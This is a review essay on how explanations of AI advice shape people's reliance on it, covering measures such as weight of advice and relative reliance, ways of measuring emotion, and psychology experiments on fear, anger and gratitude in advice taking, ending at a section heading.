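# Explanations of AI advice and how people rely on it under emotional load

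## What reliance, explanation and emotional load mean, and how they are measured

AI systems now advise people on matters such as medical tests, loans and investments, and many give reasons for their advice. The person still makes the decision. Consider a man whose chest scan shows a nine-millimetre growth in one lung. An AI system recommends a biopsy this week rather than a second scan in three months, based on the growth's size, its ragged edge and his thirty years of smoking. His doctor leaves the choice to him. He is frightened, and after reading the reasons twice he could not repeat them. He could reject a correct recommendation, which may give a cancer three more months to grow, or accept a wrong one and have a needle put into his lung unnecessarily.

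The list is meant to help a person see why a system gave its advice, so that they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction have tested many times whether explanations do this, mostly on volunteers with little at stake. Psychologists have separately studied how fear, anger and excitement affect judgement. Understanding the case of the man in the clinic requires both literatures, but they use different terms and measures, so this section starts with definitions.

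### What counts as an explanation

In this field, an explanation is information that accompanies a piece of AI advice and concerns why the system gave it. The man's list is a rough example of feature importance, which assigns each input a number for how strongly, and in which direction, it pushed the output. For text, this is usually shown by highlighting. In an experiment described in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the interface highlighted the words that had moved the AI towards its verdict.

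The clinic could have given him a different kind of explanation. An example-based explanation would show earlier scans with growths like his and what the biopsies found. A counterfactual explanation would name a change that would have flipped the advice, such as that the system would have recommended waiting if the growth had measured six millimetres. Stated confidence, say 82% sure, counts as an explanation only loosely, because it gives no reasons for the advice. A language model could also write him a paragraph in the tone of a considerate consultant.

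Explanations written in prose need particular care. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier work that people who get long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so readers can't tell the two apart by style.

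A deeper problem, which affects every form of explanation to some degree, is that the reasons on the screen may not be the ones the model used. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output, and it can easily be one without the other. Suppose the lung model has learned that scans from one machine, which the hospital keeps for its sickest patients, tend to show cancer. A language model that writes the accompanying paragraph may well mention the ragged edge and the smoking, since doctors usually mention those. The paragraph would make medical sense but wouldn't reflect how the lung model reached its output.

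Feature importance has a milder version of the same problem. LIME, the technique behind the highlighted hotel reviews, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output shifts, and fits a simple model to those shifts. The highlights describe this simple model, which only approximates the one giving the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that an explanation can be wrong when the advice is right, and the other way round.

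A bad reason can still be useful. If an explanation lists thirty years of smoking and the man has never smoked, he has strong grounds for doubting the recommendation. This is the main way an explanation could help someone catch an error, but it works only if he knows something relevant and checks the explanation against it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and then follow wrong advice more readily. Their theory does not settle which effect is larger.

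### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of following AI advice. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help a person reach his goals when the outcome is uncertain and he could come to harm. The two often occur together, but not always. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts his adviser but decides that following the advice is still his best option. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence also influence what people do. The man in the clinic might agree to the biopsy only because he cannot bear to wait three months, and so rely on the AI's recommendation without having any opinion of the AI.

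Researchers measure trust by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had participants rate four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. To measure reliance, researchers have to look at what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the system correlated with their actual agreement with its advice at r = 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites studies where the gap between reported trust and actual reliance was wide enough that one team coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". An experiment that finds frightened people report less trust in an AI system therefore does not show that they follow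 its advice less.

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the advice is correct. *Appropriate reliance* means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. *Overreliance* is following incorrect advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. To avoid both errors, a person needs *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

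All of these terms require a known correct answer, which the hotel reviews have. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer, and this is partly true of the biopsy. The growth either is or isn't cancer, but whether a biopsy this week is the right choice also depends on how the man weighs a small risk of a collapsed lung against three months of not knowing. Even a sound recommendation can turn out badly. Experimenters mostly avoid this difficulty by choosing tasks with known answers, which is reasonable but leaves out many of the decisions that frighten people most.

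### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The standard procedure is the *judge–advisor system*: a person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is then

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the man guesses that 3 in 10 growths like his are cancerous, the AI system estimates 7 in 10, and he then revises his guess to 5 in 10, the weight is (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it fully.

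*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Averaging two independent estimates would mean moving 50% and usually improves accuracy, so people generally give advice slightly too little weight.

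The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Someone who starts at 7, hears 7 and stays at 7 may have accepted the advice or ignored it, and the answers are the same either way. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of its answers for this reason. The weight can also become very large when the first answer is close to the advice. For example, a first answer of 3, advice of 3.1 and a final answer of 4 give a weight of 10. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows the common practice of setting any value above 1 to 1.

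Like *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, that study uses absolute differences in both the numerator and the denominator, which can mislead. If a person first answers 3, is advised 7, and then moves away from the advice to 1, the score is |1 − 3| / |7 − 3| = 0.5, the same as for someone who moved halfway towards the advice. With signed differences, the score is −0.5. People rarely move away from advice about flight distances, but they might when they are angry. The choice of formula then matters, unless the researchers first exclude every final answer that falls outside the range between the first answer and the advice.

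Averages can also hide differences in how people use advice. Love and colleagues explain that a mean weight of 0.3 may come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. This difference matters for design. In their own experiment, 89 participants estimated proportions of coloured pixels with a machine's help. Steady averaging was the most common pattern, but the researchers could establish this only because each participant made many similar judgements.

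The largest limitation of weight of advice is that it doesn't measure whether the person or the advice was right. The man's move from 3 to 5 scores 0.5 whether the true figure for the growths is 7 in 10, in which case he halved his error, or 3 in 10, in which case he abandoned a correct answer.

### One hundred decisions

Measuring correctness requires counting cases. Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then again after seeing AI advice. The user's first answer is right in 60 of them and the AI's in 75. Both are right in 45, only the AI is right in 30, only the user is right in 15, and both are wrong in 10. If the user reconsiders only when the AI disagrees, the answer can change only in the 45 decisions where one is right and the other is wrong.

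If the user sees explanation A, they switch to the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 cases where only the AI was right and in 5 of the 15 where only the user was right. If they see explanation B, they switch in 27 of the 30 and in 14 of the 15.

| First answers | Cases | Right in the end, explanation A | Right in the end, explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 20 | 27 |
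| Only the user right | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 73 |

Users relied on the advice more with explanation B, switching 41 times compared with 25 for the other explanation, but they made worse decisions. A company that compared the two explanations by how often users took the advice would choose B.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that separates the two. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often users switch to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. It is 20/30, or 67%, with A and 27/30, or 90%, with B. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often users keep their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. It is 10/15, or 67%, with A and 1/15, or 7%, with B. The shortfall from 100% is underreliance for RAIR and overreliance for RSR. B reduced underreliance to 10%, but users abandoned 14 of the 15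 correct first answers that the AI contradicted. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar but much milder pattern with real explanations. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based ones and lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

A different calculation makes B look even worse. Count every case, including those where user and AI agreed from the start, and ask how often the user's final answer matches the AI's. With B, it matches in 72 of the 75 cases where the AI is right, which is 96%, and in 24 of the 25 where the AI is wrong, which is also 96%. The final answers show no discrimination whatever. Schoeffer and colleagues give the accuracy to expect from a user like this, who follows a share *a* of the advice regardless of its quality, when the AI is right with probability *p*:

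accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

With *a* = 0.96 and *p* = 0.75, an undiscriminating user would score 0.73 on average, which is exactly B's score. With A, the final answer matches the AI's in 80 of the 100 cases. An undiscriminating user with that match rate would get 65 answers right on average, but A's user got 75.

A user who always followed the AI would also get 75 right, the same score as with A, without having to read anything. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person with the AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. A doesn't meet this standard because it only ties with the AI. Most other researchers apply the term case by case. B still raised the user's score from 60 right answers to 73. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a user learned to spot errors or deferred to an AI that is more accurate than they are. The difference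 matters when the AI gets worse or meets a kind of patient that it handles badly.

Studies count overreliance in different ways. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten score reliance on final answers only, so they count cases where the user was initially wrong and the AI was also wrong as overreliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude those cases because the user would have erred without any AI. The remaining two classify the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or detrimental. With explanation A, the user and the AI were both wrong in ten cases, so the user follows incorrect advice 60% of the time (15 of 25) by the first method and 33% (5 of 15) by the second. Comparing overreliance rates from two papers therefore requires checking which method each used.

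Schoeffer and colleagues object to measures that start from a first answer because many real decisions include no such answer, and because people who have committed to one may then cling to it. The man in the clinic, for example, saw his scan result and the recommendation together. These measures can also rest on few decisions per person. Each participant in the hotel experiment judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. Unaided, people were right on a little over half of the reviews, so a typical participant had perhaps four chances to correctly reject the AI's advice. A different decision on one of those reviews would change that person's RSR by 25 percentage points. Averaging over a hundred people reduces this noise, but it remains a problem for comparing how the same person behaves when calm and when afraid.

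### Emotional load, and how to measure it

*Emotional load* means emotion strong enough to affect attention, understanding or judgement while a person decides. Psychologists commonly describe a feeling by two dimensions. *Arousal* is how activated the person feels, from calm to excited or agitated. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Contentment and gloom are both low in arousal, but contentment is pleasant and gloom is unpleasant. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so the two dimensions hardly separate them, even though a frightened person and a furious one may treat an adviser quite differently.

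The source of the emotion matters too. *Integral emotion* comes from the decision, the advice or the explanation itself, like the man's fear of cancer. *Incidental emotion* comes from elsewhere. If he had quarrelled with his brother in the car park, he would bring that anger into the room even though it had nothing to do with his lungs. His fear at least reflects how much is at stake, but the anger is irrelevant to the biopsy, so if it changes his answer, the change looks like an error.

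An explanation can itself cause integral emotion. For example, "Ragged edge, typical of malignant growths" gives information about a model's output, but it is also terrifying to read. So if researchers measure fear only after people have seen the explanation, they cannot tell whether fear changed how people responded to the explanation or the explanation caused the fear.

The simplest way to measure emotion is to ask people how they feel. The Self-Assessment Manikin, developed by the psychologist Peter Lang, does this with rows of cartoon figures and almost no words. People mark one figure in each row. The first row runs from smiling to frowning and measures valence, and the second runs from wide-eyed and agitated to sleepy and measures arousal. The third runs from tiny to huge and measures how much in control people feel, which helps distinguish anger from fear, since angry people usually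 feel more in control than frightened ones. The scale takes a few seconds and works across languages, but it records only what people notice and are willing to admit. It also interrupts them, and stopping to rate a feeling may change it. Researchers who wait until the end of the task avoid the interruption, but they measure people's memory of the feeling rather than the feeling itself.

A chest strap or wristband can record heart rate continuously without interrupting the participant. Heart rate often rises with arousal, but it does not indicate valence. A person who has just won money and a person who has just heard bad news can have the same pulse. Heart rate also rises with coffee, climbing stairs, talking and hard thinking, and it can briefly slow when a person focuses on something unpleasant, so even the direction of change is not a fully reliable sign of arousal. Resting rates differ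 a great deal between people, so researchers compare each person with their own baseline. Some researchers prefer skin conductance, which changes slightly with sweating. It tracks arousal more directly but does not indicate valence either.

Facial analysis software estimates emotion from video. It tracks points on the face, estimates which muscles moved, and turns the movements into scores for valence or for particular emotions. The last step is unreliable because people also frown when they concentrate, smile when they are embarrassed, and keep a straight face in front of a doctor. Someone who frowns while working through a difficult explanation may get a high score for anger. Poor light and a turned head add errors, and a program trained on actors' posed expressions may do badly with the faint ones people make alone at a screen.

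None of these measures is good enough alone, and combining them helps only up to a point, because they often disagree and there is no independent standard for deciding which is right. Researchers usually compromise by pairing a rating with a bodily signal. Those who study reliance have mostly not dealt with this problem. The self-report measures that Raees and Papangelis collected from their 22 studies include confidence, mental demand and enjoyment, but not fear or arousal.

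Studies of emotion have the opposite weakness. Most of them record whether people follow advice but not whether they should have. In the example of the hundred decisions, suppose calm users switch to the AI's answer in 25 of the 45 disagreements and frightened users in 41. Fear has clearly increased reliance, but the number of switches doesn't show whether it helped or harmed. Depending on which disagreements they switch in, calm users could end up with anywhere from 55 to 85 right answers, and frightened users with anywhere from 71 to 79. This will matter for the experiments in which researchers track people's arousal while they choose between lotteries with AI advice.

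### Stress, time pressure and mental workload

Much of the evidence on "pressure" does not concern emotion. *Time pressure* is a situation in which a person has less time than the task requires. *Mental workload* is how much attention and memory the task takes up. *Stress* is a person's reaction, partly bodily, to demands they feel unable to meet. It usually involves unpleasant emotion, but not any particular one.

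Time pressure, workload and emotional load don't always occur together. An experienced emergency dispatcher may have twenty seconds to decide and feel perfectly calm. An accountant in the last week of the tax year has a heavy workload and may be mainly bored. The man with the growth in his lung is terrified, though he has only one yes-or-no decision to make and can take several days over it.

Emotional load, time pressure and task difficulty are easier to separate by definition than by measurement. Heart rate can go up with all three. Cortisol, a hormone measured in saliva as a sign of stress, usually peaks twenty minutes or more after the upset begins, which is far too late to link it to one decision among many. The most common workload questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, has six scales, one of which measures frustration, an emotion. A participant who finds the AI infuriating will therefore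 score as more heavily loaded, even on an easy task. An experimenter who wants to attribute a change in reliance to fear has to vary the fear while keeping the deadline and the difficulty the same, but on a busy night in a hospital all three vary at once.

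## What psychology predicts: emotion, judgement and advice from other people

Psychologists can vary a feeling while keeping a task's deadline and difficulty the same. They show people a film clip, or ask them to write about a bad memory, and then give them an unrelated task. Most of the evidence on emotion and advice comes from experiments like these. The advisers are people rather than AI systems and hardly ever give reasons, so the results apply to explained AI advice mainly through the theories behind them. Those theories differ on what the frightened man in the clinic will do with his list.

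### How emotion might change judgement

*Appraisal theory* holds that each emotion includes a quick judgement of how certain a situation is, who caused it and whether anyone can control it. A frightened person feels that something bad may happen and that they can do little about it. An angry person is sure of what happened, blames someone for it and feels able to act. These judgements carry over to the next decision, even an unrelated one. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people were about as optimistic as happy people.

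The theory predicts that fear will make the man in the clinic doubt his own view and rely on the recommendation. Anger at his brother would make him surer of himself and less likely to take advice. Fear should also make him read the reasons for the recommendation, because people who feel uncertain want more certainty. Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton (2001) found that people feeling an emotion associated with certainty, such as anger, gave more weight to a writer's credentials than people feeling an emotion associated with uncertainty. An angry patient might therefore ask who built the system and skip the list of reasons.

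A second theory, *feelings as information*, is that people use their mood as evidence about whatever they are judging. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. On this account, a grateful person takes their own warm feeling as a sign that an adviser is trustworthy, and the effect should fade once they notice what caused the feeling. However, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) found almost no link between weather and life satisfaction in answers from about a million Americans. Feelings stronger than those caused by the weather may still affect judgement.

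A good mood can also make people feel that nothing is wrong and that they don't need to think carefully. Herbert Bless and colleagues (1990) found that weak arguments persuaded happy students about as well as strong ones, while sad students responded mainly to the strong ones. An explanation is an argument for following advice, so a bad explanation should convince happy users more easily than sad ones.

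Other psychologists emphasise *capacity*. Worry uses the same limited working memory that people need to read and compare. To catch a false reason, such as the thirty years of smoking, a patient has to hold it in mind while he compares it with what he knows. A patient who is also worrying about dying may not manage this, and may trust the system simply because it gave reasons.

The last account concerns arousal. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose a white box over a black one by giving them an electric shock for each mistake. Stronger shocks produced faster learning when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but medium shocks worked best when they were hard to tell apart. Later psychologists turned this into a general law that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, with the fall starting earlier on difficult tasks. In 1959 J. A. Easterbrook proposed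 that arousal narrows attention, which at first helps a person ignore distractions but eventually makes him miss things he needs. A moderately worried patient should therefore use an explanation better than a bored or panicking patient would, and as arousal rises, his use of a long list should get worse before his use of a short one does.

The evidence for this well-known curve is limited. Yerkes and Dodson varied shocks, not arousal, and tested only a few mice at each setting. Heart rate, alertness and fear don't rise and fall together, so it isn't clear what the horizontal axis should measure. Since nobody knows in advance where the peak lies for a given task, a researcher can fit the curve to almost any result by placing people on either side of the peak. The curve also describes how well people perform, while the U-shaped relation in later lottery experiments is between arousal and following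 AI advice.

### Two papers with a problem

Two papers dominate the research on emotion and advice from other people. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) compared anger with gratitude, and *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) studied anxiety. Francesca Gino, the first author of both, lost her tenure and her job at Harvard in May 2025 after allegations of data fraud (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). The university's investigation concluded that she had intentionally committed misconduct, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. She maintains her innocence (Poets&Quants, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025).

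The accusations centre on at least four papers about other subjects, but outsiders may have no way to check the advice experiments. The Many Co-Authors project invited Gino's 143 co-authors to say where their data came from, and it publishes their answers without vetting them. For the 2008 paper, Maurice Schweitzer told the project that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had access to the raw files, and that he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. For the 2012 paper, the project lists Gino as involved in five of the eight experiments and gives "don't know" for the other three.

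Readers of journal articles ordinarily assume that someone could check the data if necessary, but no one can do so for the 2008 experiments. This does not show that the findings are false.

### Anger, gratitude and the weight of strangers

In the first of the 2008 experiments, 109 students looked at photographs of three people and guessed how much each one weighed. They then watched one of three film clips, which they believed belonged to a separate study. One showed a man being treated unfairly, another a man receiving an unexpected favour from his colleagues, and the third fish on the Great Barrier Reef. The first two groups wrote about how they would feel in the man's situation, and the third wrote about their daily activities. Everyone then saw the photographs again, with guesses supposedly from another participant, and gave a final answer. The second experiment repeated this with 107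 people and added questions about trust.

| Feeling | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second experiment | Error reduced by, first experiment | Error reduced by, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 4.65 lb | 3.49 lb |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 4.53 lb | 5.46 lb |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 9.52 lb | 8.30 lb |

Psychologists often express the difference between two averages as *d*, which is that difference divided by the spread of individual scores. They call a *d* of 0.8 large. People gave advice more weight when they were grateful than when they were in a neutral state, with a *d* of about 1.2 in both experiments. They gave it less weight when they were angry, with a *d* of 0.58 in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second.

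These effects are surprisingly large. In the first experiment, the weight given to advice differed by 38 percentage points between angry and grateful students. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, describing an adviser as good rather than poor raised that weight by 16 points. If the experiment's result is right, a scene of about 90 seconds about a stranger's good luck, plus a few minutes of writing, matters more than twice as much as the adviser's quality. That seems unlikely as a general rule, and it would be a reason for caution even if nobody had questioned Gino's work.

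Every piece of advice was within ten pounds of the truth, while the students' own first guesses were off by 22 to 24 pounds on average. Following the advice was therefore almost always a good idea, which left very little room for overreliance. The only demonstrated reason gratitude made people more accurate is that it made them follow the advice more. Gino and Schweitzer acknowledge that gratitude would probably hurt people who had good estimates and got bad advice. The harm from anger is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests, since angry students in the first experiment improved slightly more than neutral ones.

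Trust seemed to explain the effect. Before seeing the advice in the second experiment, participants rated how far they would trust its source, known only as Participant 11, for example to repay a $40 loan. The grateful group averaged 4.67 out of 7, the neutral group 2.84 and the angry group 2.39. Once the researchers took trust into account, most of the difference in advice taking disappeared. In five earlier experiments on happiness, gratitude, anger and guilt, described by Knowledge at Wharton, Jennifer Dunn and Schweitzer reported that unrelated feelings change trust. Gino did not co-author that work, so the claim that unrelated feelings change trust doesn't depend on her data.

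Dunn and Schweitzer's results also suggest a limit on which emotions carry over. Anger and gratitude, which are usually about what other people have done, affected judgements of other people, while guilt and pride, which are usually about oneself, did not. Whether the patient's anger at his brother would affect his judgement of a lung-scan model may therefore depend on whether he thinks of the model as a kind of person. A chatty paragraph from a language model gives him more reason to do so than a number on a screen, which gives him little.

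### Shame and pride

De Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti (2014), in *Emotions in advice taking*, provide the best independent support for the contrast between anger and gratitude. They argued that the effect of an emotion depends on the combination of its valence and its *agency*, meaning whether it is directed at oneself or at someone else. They compared gratitude, anger, pride and shame across five experiments, using several ways of inducing emotion and several measures of advice taking. As Gaskell summarises the pattern in *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation*, people took more advice when they felt grateful than when they felt angry, and more when ashamed than when proud.

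People discount what others tell them when they feel bad about someone else, but listen when they feel bad about themselves. This is a problem for any theory that predicts reliance from valence alone.

de Hooge and colleagues found that the adviser's perceived ability carried the effect, whereas the 2008 paper pointed to trust. The difference matters for AI. It is odd to ask whether a lung-scan model would pay back $40, but quite natural to ask whether it is good at reading scans. If ability is what counts, the results should transfer to machines more easily. Fear is harder to place in this scheme, because a man who is afraid of cancer isn't really directing the feeling at himself or at anyone else.

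### Anxiety and bad advice

The 2012 paper is the most relevant to appropriate reliance, because Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer varied the quality of the advice. Its eight experiments had 979 participants in total. The researchers expected anxiety to have its effect by lowering self-confidence. Anxious people would doubt their own estimates, consider a wider range of answers plausible, and therefore find even poor advice reasonable.

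In the first experiment, 102 students guessed weights from photographs and then watched either a mountaineering accident or the reef fish. When the researchers offered advice, 90% of the anxious students wanted it, compared with 72% of the others. Among those who accepted, the average weight of advice was 0.55 for the anxious group and 0.39 for the neutral one. In another experiment, the researchers played 79 students either the music from *Psycho* or Handel while they worked on a very hard maths problem. The students had a handwritten note with advice on which of five answers to choose. With *Psycho* playing, 68% followed the note, against 41% with Handel. In a direct comparison of emotions among 127 students, anxious students took more advice than neutral ones and angry students took less, as appraisal theory predicts.

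The later experiments tested whether anxious people could tell good advice from bad. In one, 103 adults rated other people's estimates of the money in a jar of coins, with some seeing reasonable estimates and others inflated ones. Neutral participants rated the reasonable estimates 5.44 out of 7 and the inflated ones 3.86. Anxious participants barely distinguished between them, giving ratings of 5.56 and 5.29. In two more experiments, the researchers told participants something about the adviser and measured how much they changed their answers in response to the advice.

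| What participants knew about the adviser | Weight of advice, neutral | Weight of advice, anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Accurate 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Earned money when the participant was accurate | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Earned money when the participant guessed too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

The bottom half of this table is the paper's closest test of explained advice. Disclosing that the adviser profits from high guesses explains why the advice might be too high and gives people a good reason to discount it. Neutral participants used this information, but anxious participants behaved as if they had not read it.

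The statistics are perhaps less clear than the pattern. To show that anxiety makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, a study must find a gap between anxious and neutral people that is larger than chance would produce. Finding that neutral people could tell the difference and anxious people couldn't isn't enough. The gap was statistically significant in the experiment with rated estimates and in the one about past accuracy. It narrowly missed significance in the conflict-of-interest experiment and in a further experiment with 189 students and advice that was far too high or far too low. The findings on anxiety also have less independent support than those on anger and gratitude.

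Researchers tested the mental capacity of 122 people with the Stroop task, in which participants name the colour of the letters when, for example, the word RED is printed in yellow. The mismatched words slowed anxious people by 8.33 seconds on average and others by 3.85, so anxiety did impair thinking. Low self-confidence predicted how much advice people took, but this impairment didn't. If that is right, shortening the explanation for a frightened patient would make it easier to read without making him less deferential. He would need something that restored his confidence in checking the advice himself, such as a plain question about whether he has ever smoked.

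One objection is that these participants received only a number from the adviser, so they had very little to process. Capacity may matter much more when the advice comes with a paragraph of reasons.

Frightened people may also want comfort. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking*, a Chinese study, assumes that anxious people look for emotional support as well as help with the problem, because anxiety is unpleasant. A kind adviser can provide both. If this is correct, a gently worded explanation could persuade the man by its tone, regardless of what it says about the edge of the growth.

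### When emotion improves a decision

Most of these experiments use incidental emotion, and the wider evidence doesn't support the conclusion that feelings only get in the way. A meta-analysis by Amanda Angie and colleagues (2011) found that specific emotions had moderate to large effects on judgement and decision-making, and that these effects differed between emotions of the same valence, such as fear and anger. Emotions therefore change decisions a good deal, but the change can be an improvement.

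Myeong-Gu Seo and Lisa Feldman Barrett (2007) followed 101 investors who made decisions in a stock-market simulation over 20 working days and reported their feelings each day. Investors with more intense feelings made better decisions on average, as did those who distinguished more precisely between their feelings. The researchers did not manipulate the investors' emotions, so some other trait could explain both findings. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the view that good decision-making is simply a matter of staying calm.

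Emotion can also help by correcting people's tendency to give advice too little weight, as gratitude does when the adviser is competent. Anger would protect people from a bad adviser, but only by making them ignore good ones too. Integral emotion is also useful, since a patient who felt no fear might not come back for the second scan.

### Predictions for explained advice

These experiments mostly left out the adviser's reasons, which explanations supply. *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, Tzioti's 2010 dissertation, describes a common account in which people discount advice because they can see the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, an explanation should increase reliance even among calm people, and it should do so for wrong advice as well as right advice unless they examine the reasons. The table shows how each emotional state might alter this effect.

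| State | Reliance | Discrimination | Use of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | More | Worse on the confidence and capacity accounts; better on the appraisal account | More wish to read it, less ability to take it in |
| Anger | Less | Probably worse, but disputed | Less, but disputed |
| Happiness | More | Worse | Less |
| High arousal | No clear prediction | Worse on difficult decisions | Fewer of the reasons, mainly the prominent ones |

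The theories conflict most over fear. Appraisal theory implies that frightened people will read an explanation carefully to resolve their uncertainty, while the capacity account implies that they will be too distracted to do so. Both could be true at different intensities, with mild worry leading people to read the explanation and terror leaving them unable to use it. The 2012 experiments suggest that fear makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, but they used mild fear and advice without explanations, and their data deserve some suspicion. The question is therefore more open than that paper suggests.

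The effect of anger is disputed for a different reason. Tiedens and Linton's results imply that anger makes people careless because it makes them feel certain. But Wesley Moons and Diane Mackie (2007) found that angry students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones better than neutral students did. Angry users may therefore be the most likely to notice a bad explanation, if they read it.

Fear and anger both involve high arousal, but in the table fear increases reliance and anger reduces it. A researcher who records only heart rate could average frightened people who follow all the advice with angry people who follow none of it, and conclude that emotion has no effect on reliance.

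## Experiments on explanations with calm participants

Researchers need to know how explanations of AI advice affect calm people before they can tell how fear or anger changes that effect. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers recruited online and paid a few pounds to judge used cars, loan applications or news claims. None of the experimenters in this section set out to cause or measure emotion, so calling their participants calm is an assumption, though a fairly safe one for tasks such as pricing a used car.

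### How an explanation can change a decision

A person who receives a recommendation can accept it, solve the problem alone, or check the reasons given for it. An explanation helps when checking those reasons takes much less work than solving the problem and still reveals mistakes in the recommendation.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes and a simulated AI in five experiments with 731 people. The AI named an exit. Without an explanation, participants could check the answer only by solving the maze themselves. When the AI also drew its route, they only had to follow the line and see whether it reached the exit. The route made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve anyway. On hard mazes, people who saw the route copied fewer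 wrong answers. Making the explanation harder to read weakened this benefit. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

The choice can be put as a comparison. Suppose a user thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*, would catch a share *d* of its errors by checking, and loses *L* from each error that gets through. Checking is worth its cost *C* if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

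In most experiments, participants gain very little by checking the AI's advice. In the loan study reported in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), participants earned a bonus of £0.12 for each correct decision and knew that the AI was 83% accurate. A check that caught every error was therefore worth 0.17 × 1 × £0.12, or about two pence. At the study's pay rate of £9 an hour, that justifies about eight seconds of checking. The man with the growth in his lung has far more to lose, which gives him far more reason to check.

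Many explanations do not make the AI's answer easy to check. Suppose a chart shows a buyer that a car's low mileage raised the AI's price estimate and that its age lowered it. The buyer could already see the mileage and the age, and still has to work out what the car is worth. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations rarely help because they rarely let anyone verify the answer. The man in the clinic can verify the years of smoking on his list, but he can verify the ragged edge only if he can read a scan.

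An explanation can also affect people who never check it, if they take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. This effect, *apparent competence*, should increase reliance on wrong advice as much as on right advice. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that even "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, can raise trust in a system.

*Shared responsibility* is a less obvious route. An explanation makes the system seem to have weighed the case and reached a view. The user then holds the system partly responsible for the outcome, feels less need to justify the decision, and examines it less carefully. Psychologists have long found that people think more carefully when they expect to answer for a judgement, so an explanation that makes them feel less accountable could make them careless.

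If explanations make advice easier to check, people should reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If explanations make the AI seem more competent, or make people feel that it shares responsibility for the decision, people should accept more advice, whether right or wrong. An experimenter who records only decisions therefore cannot tell these last two effects apart.

### The early disappointment

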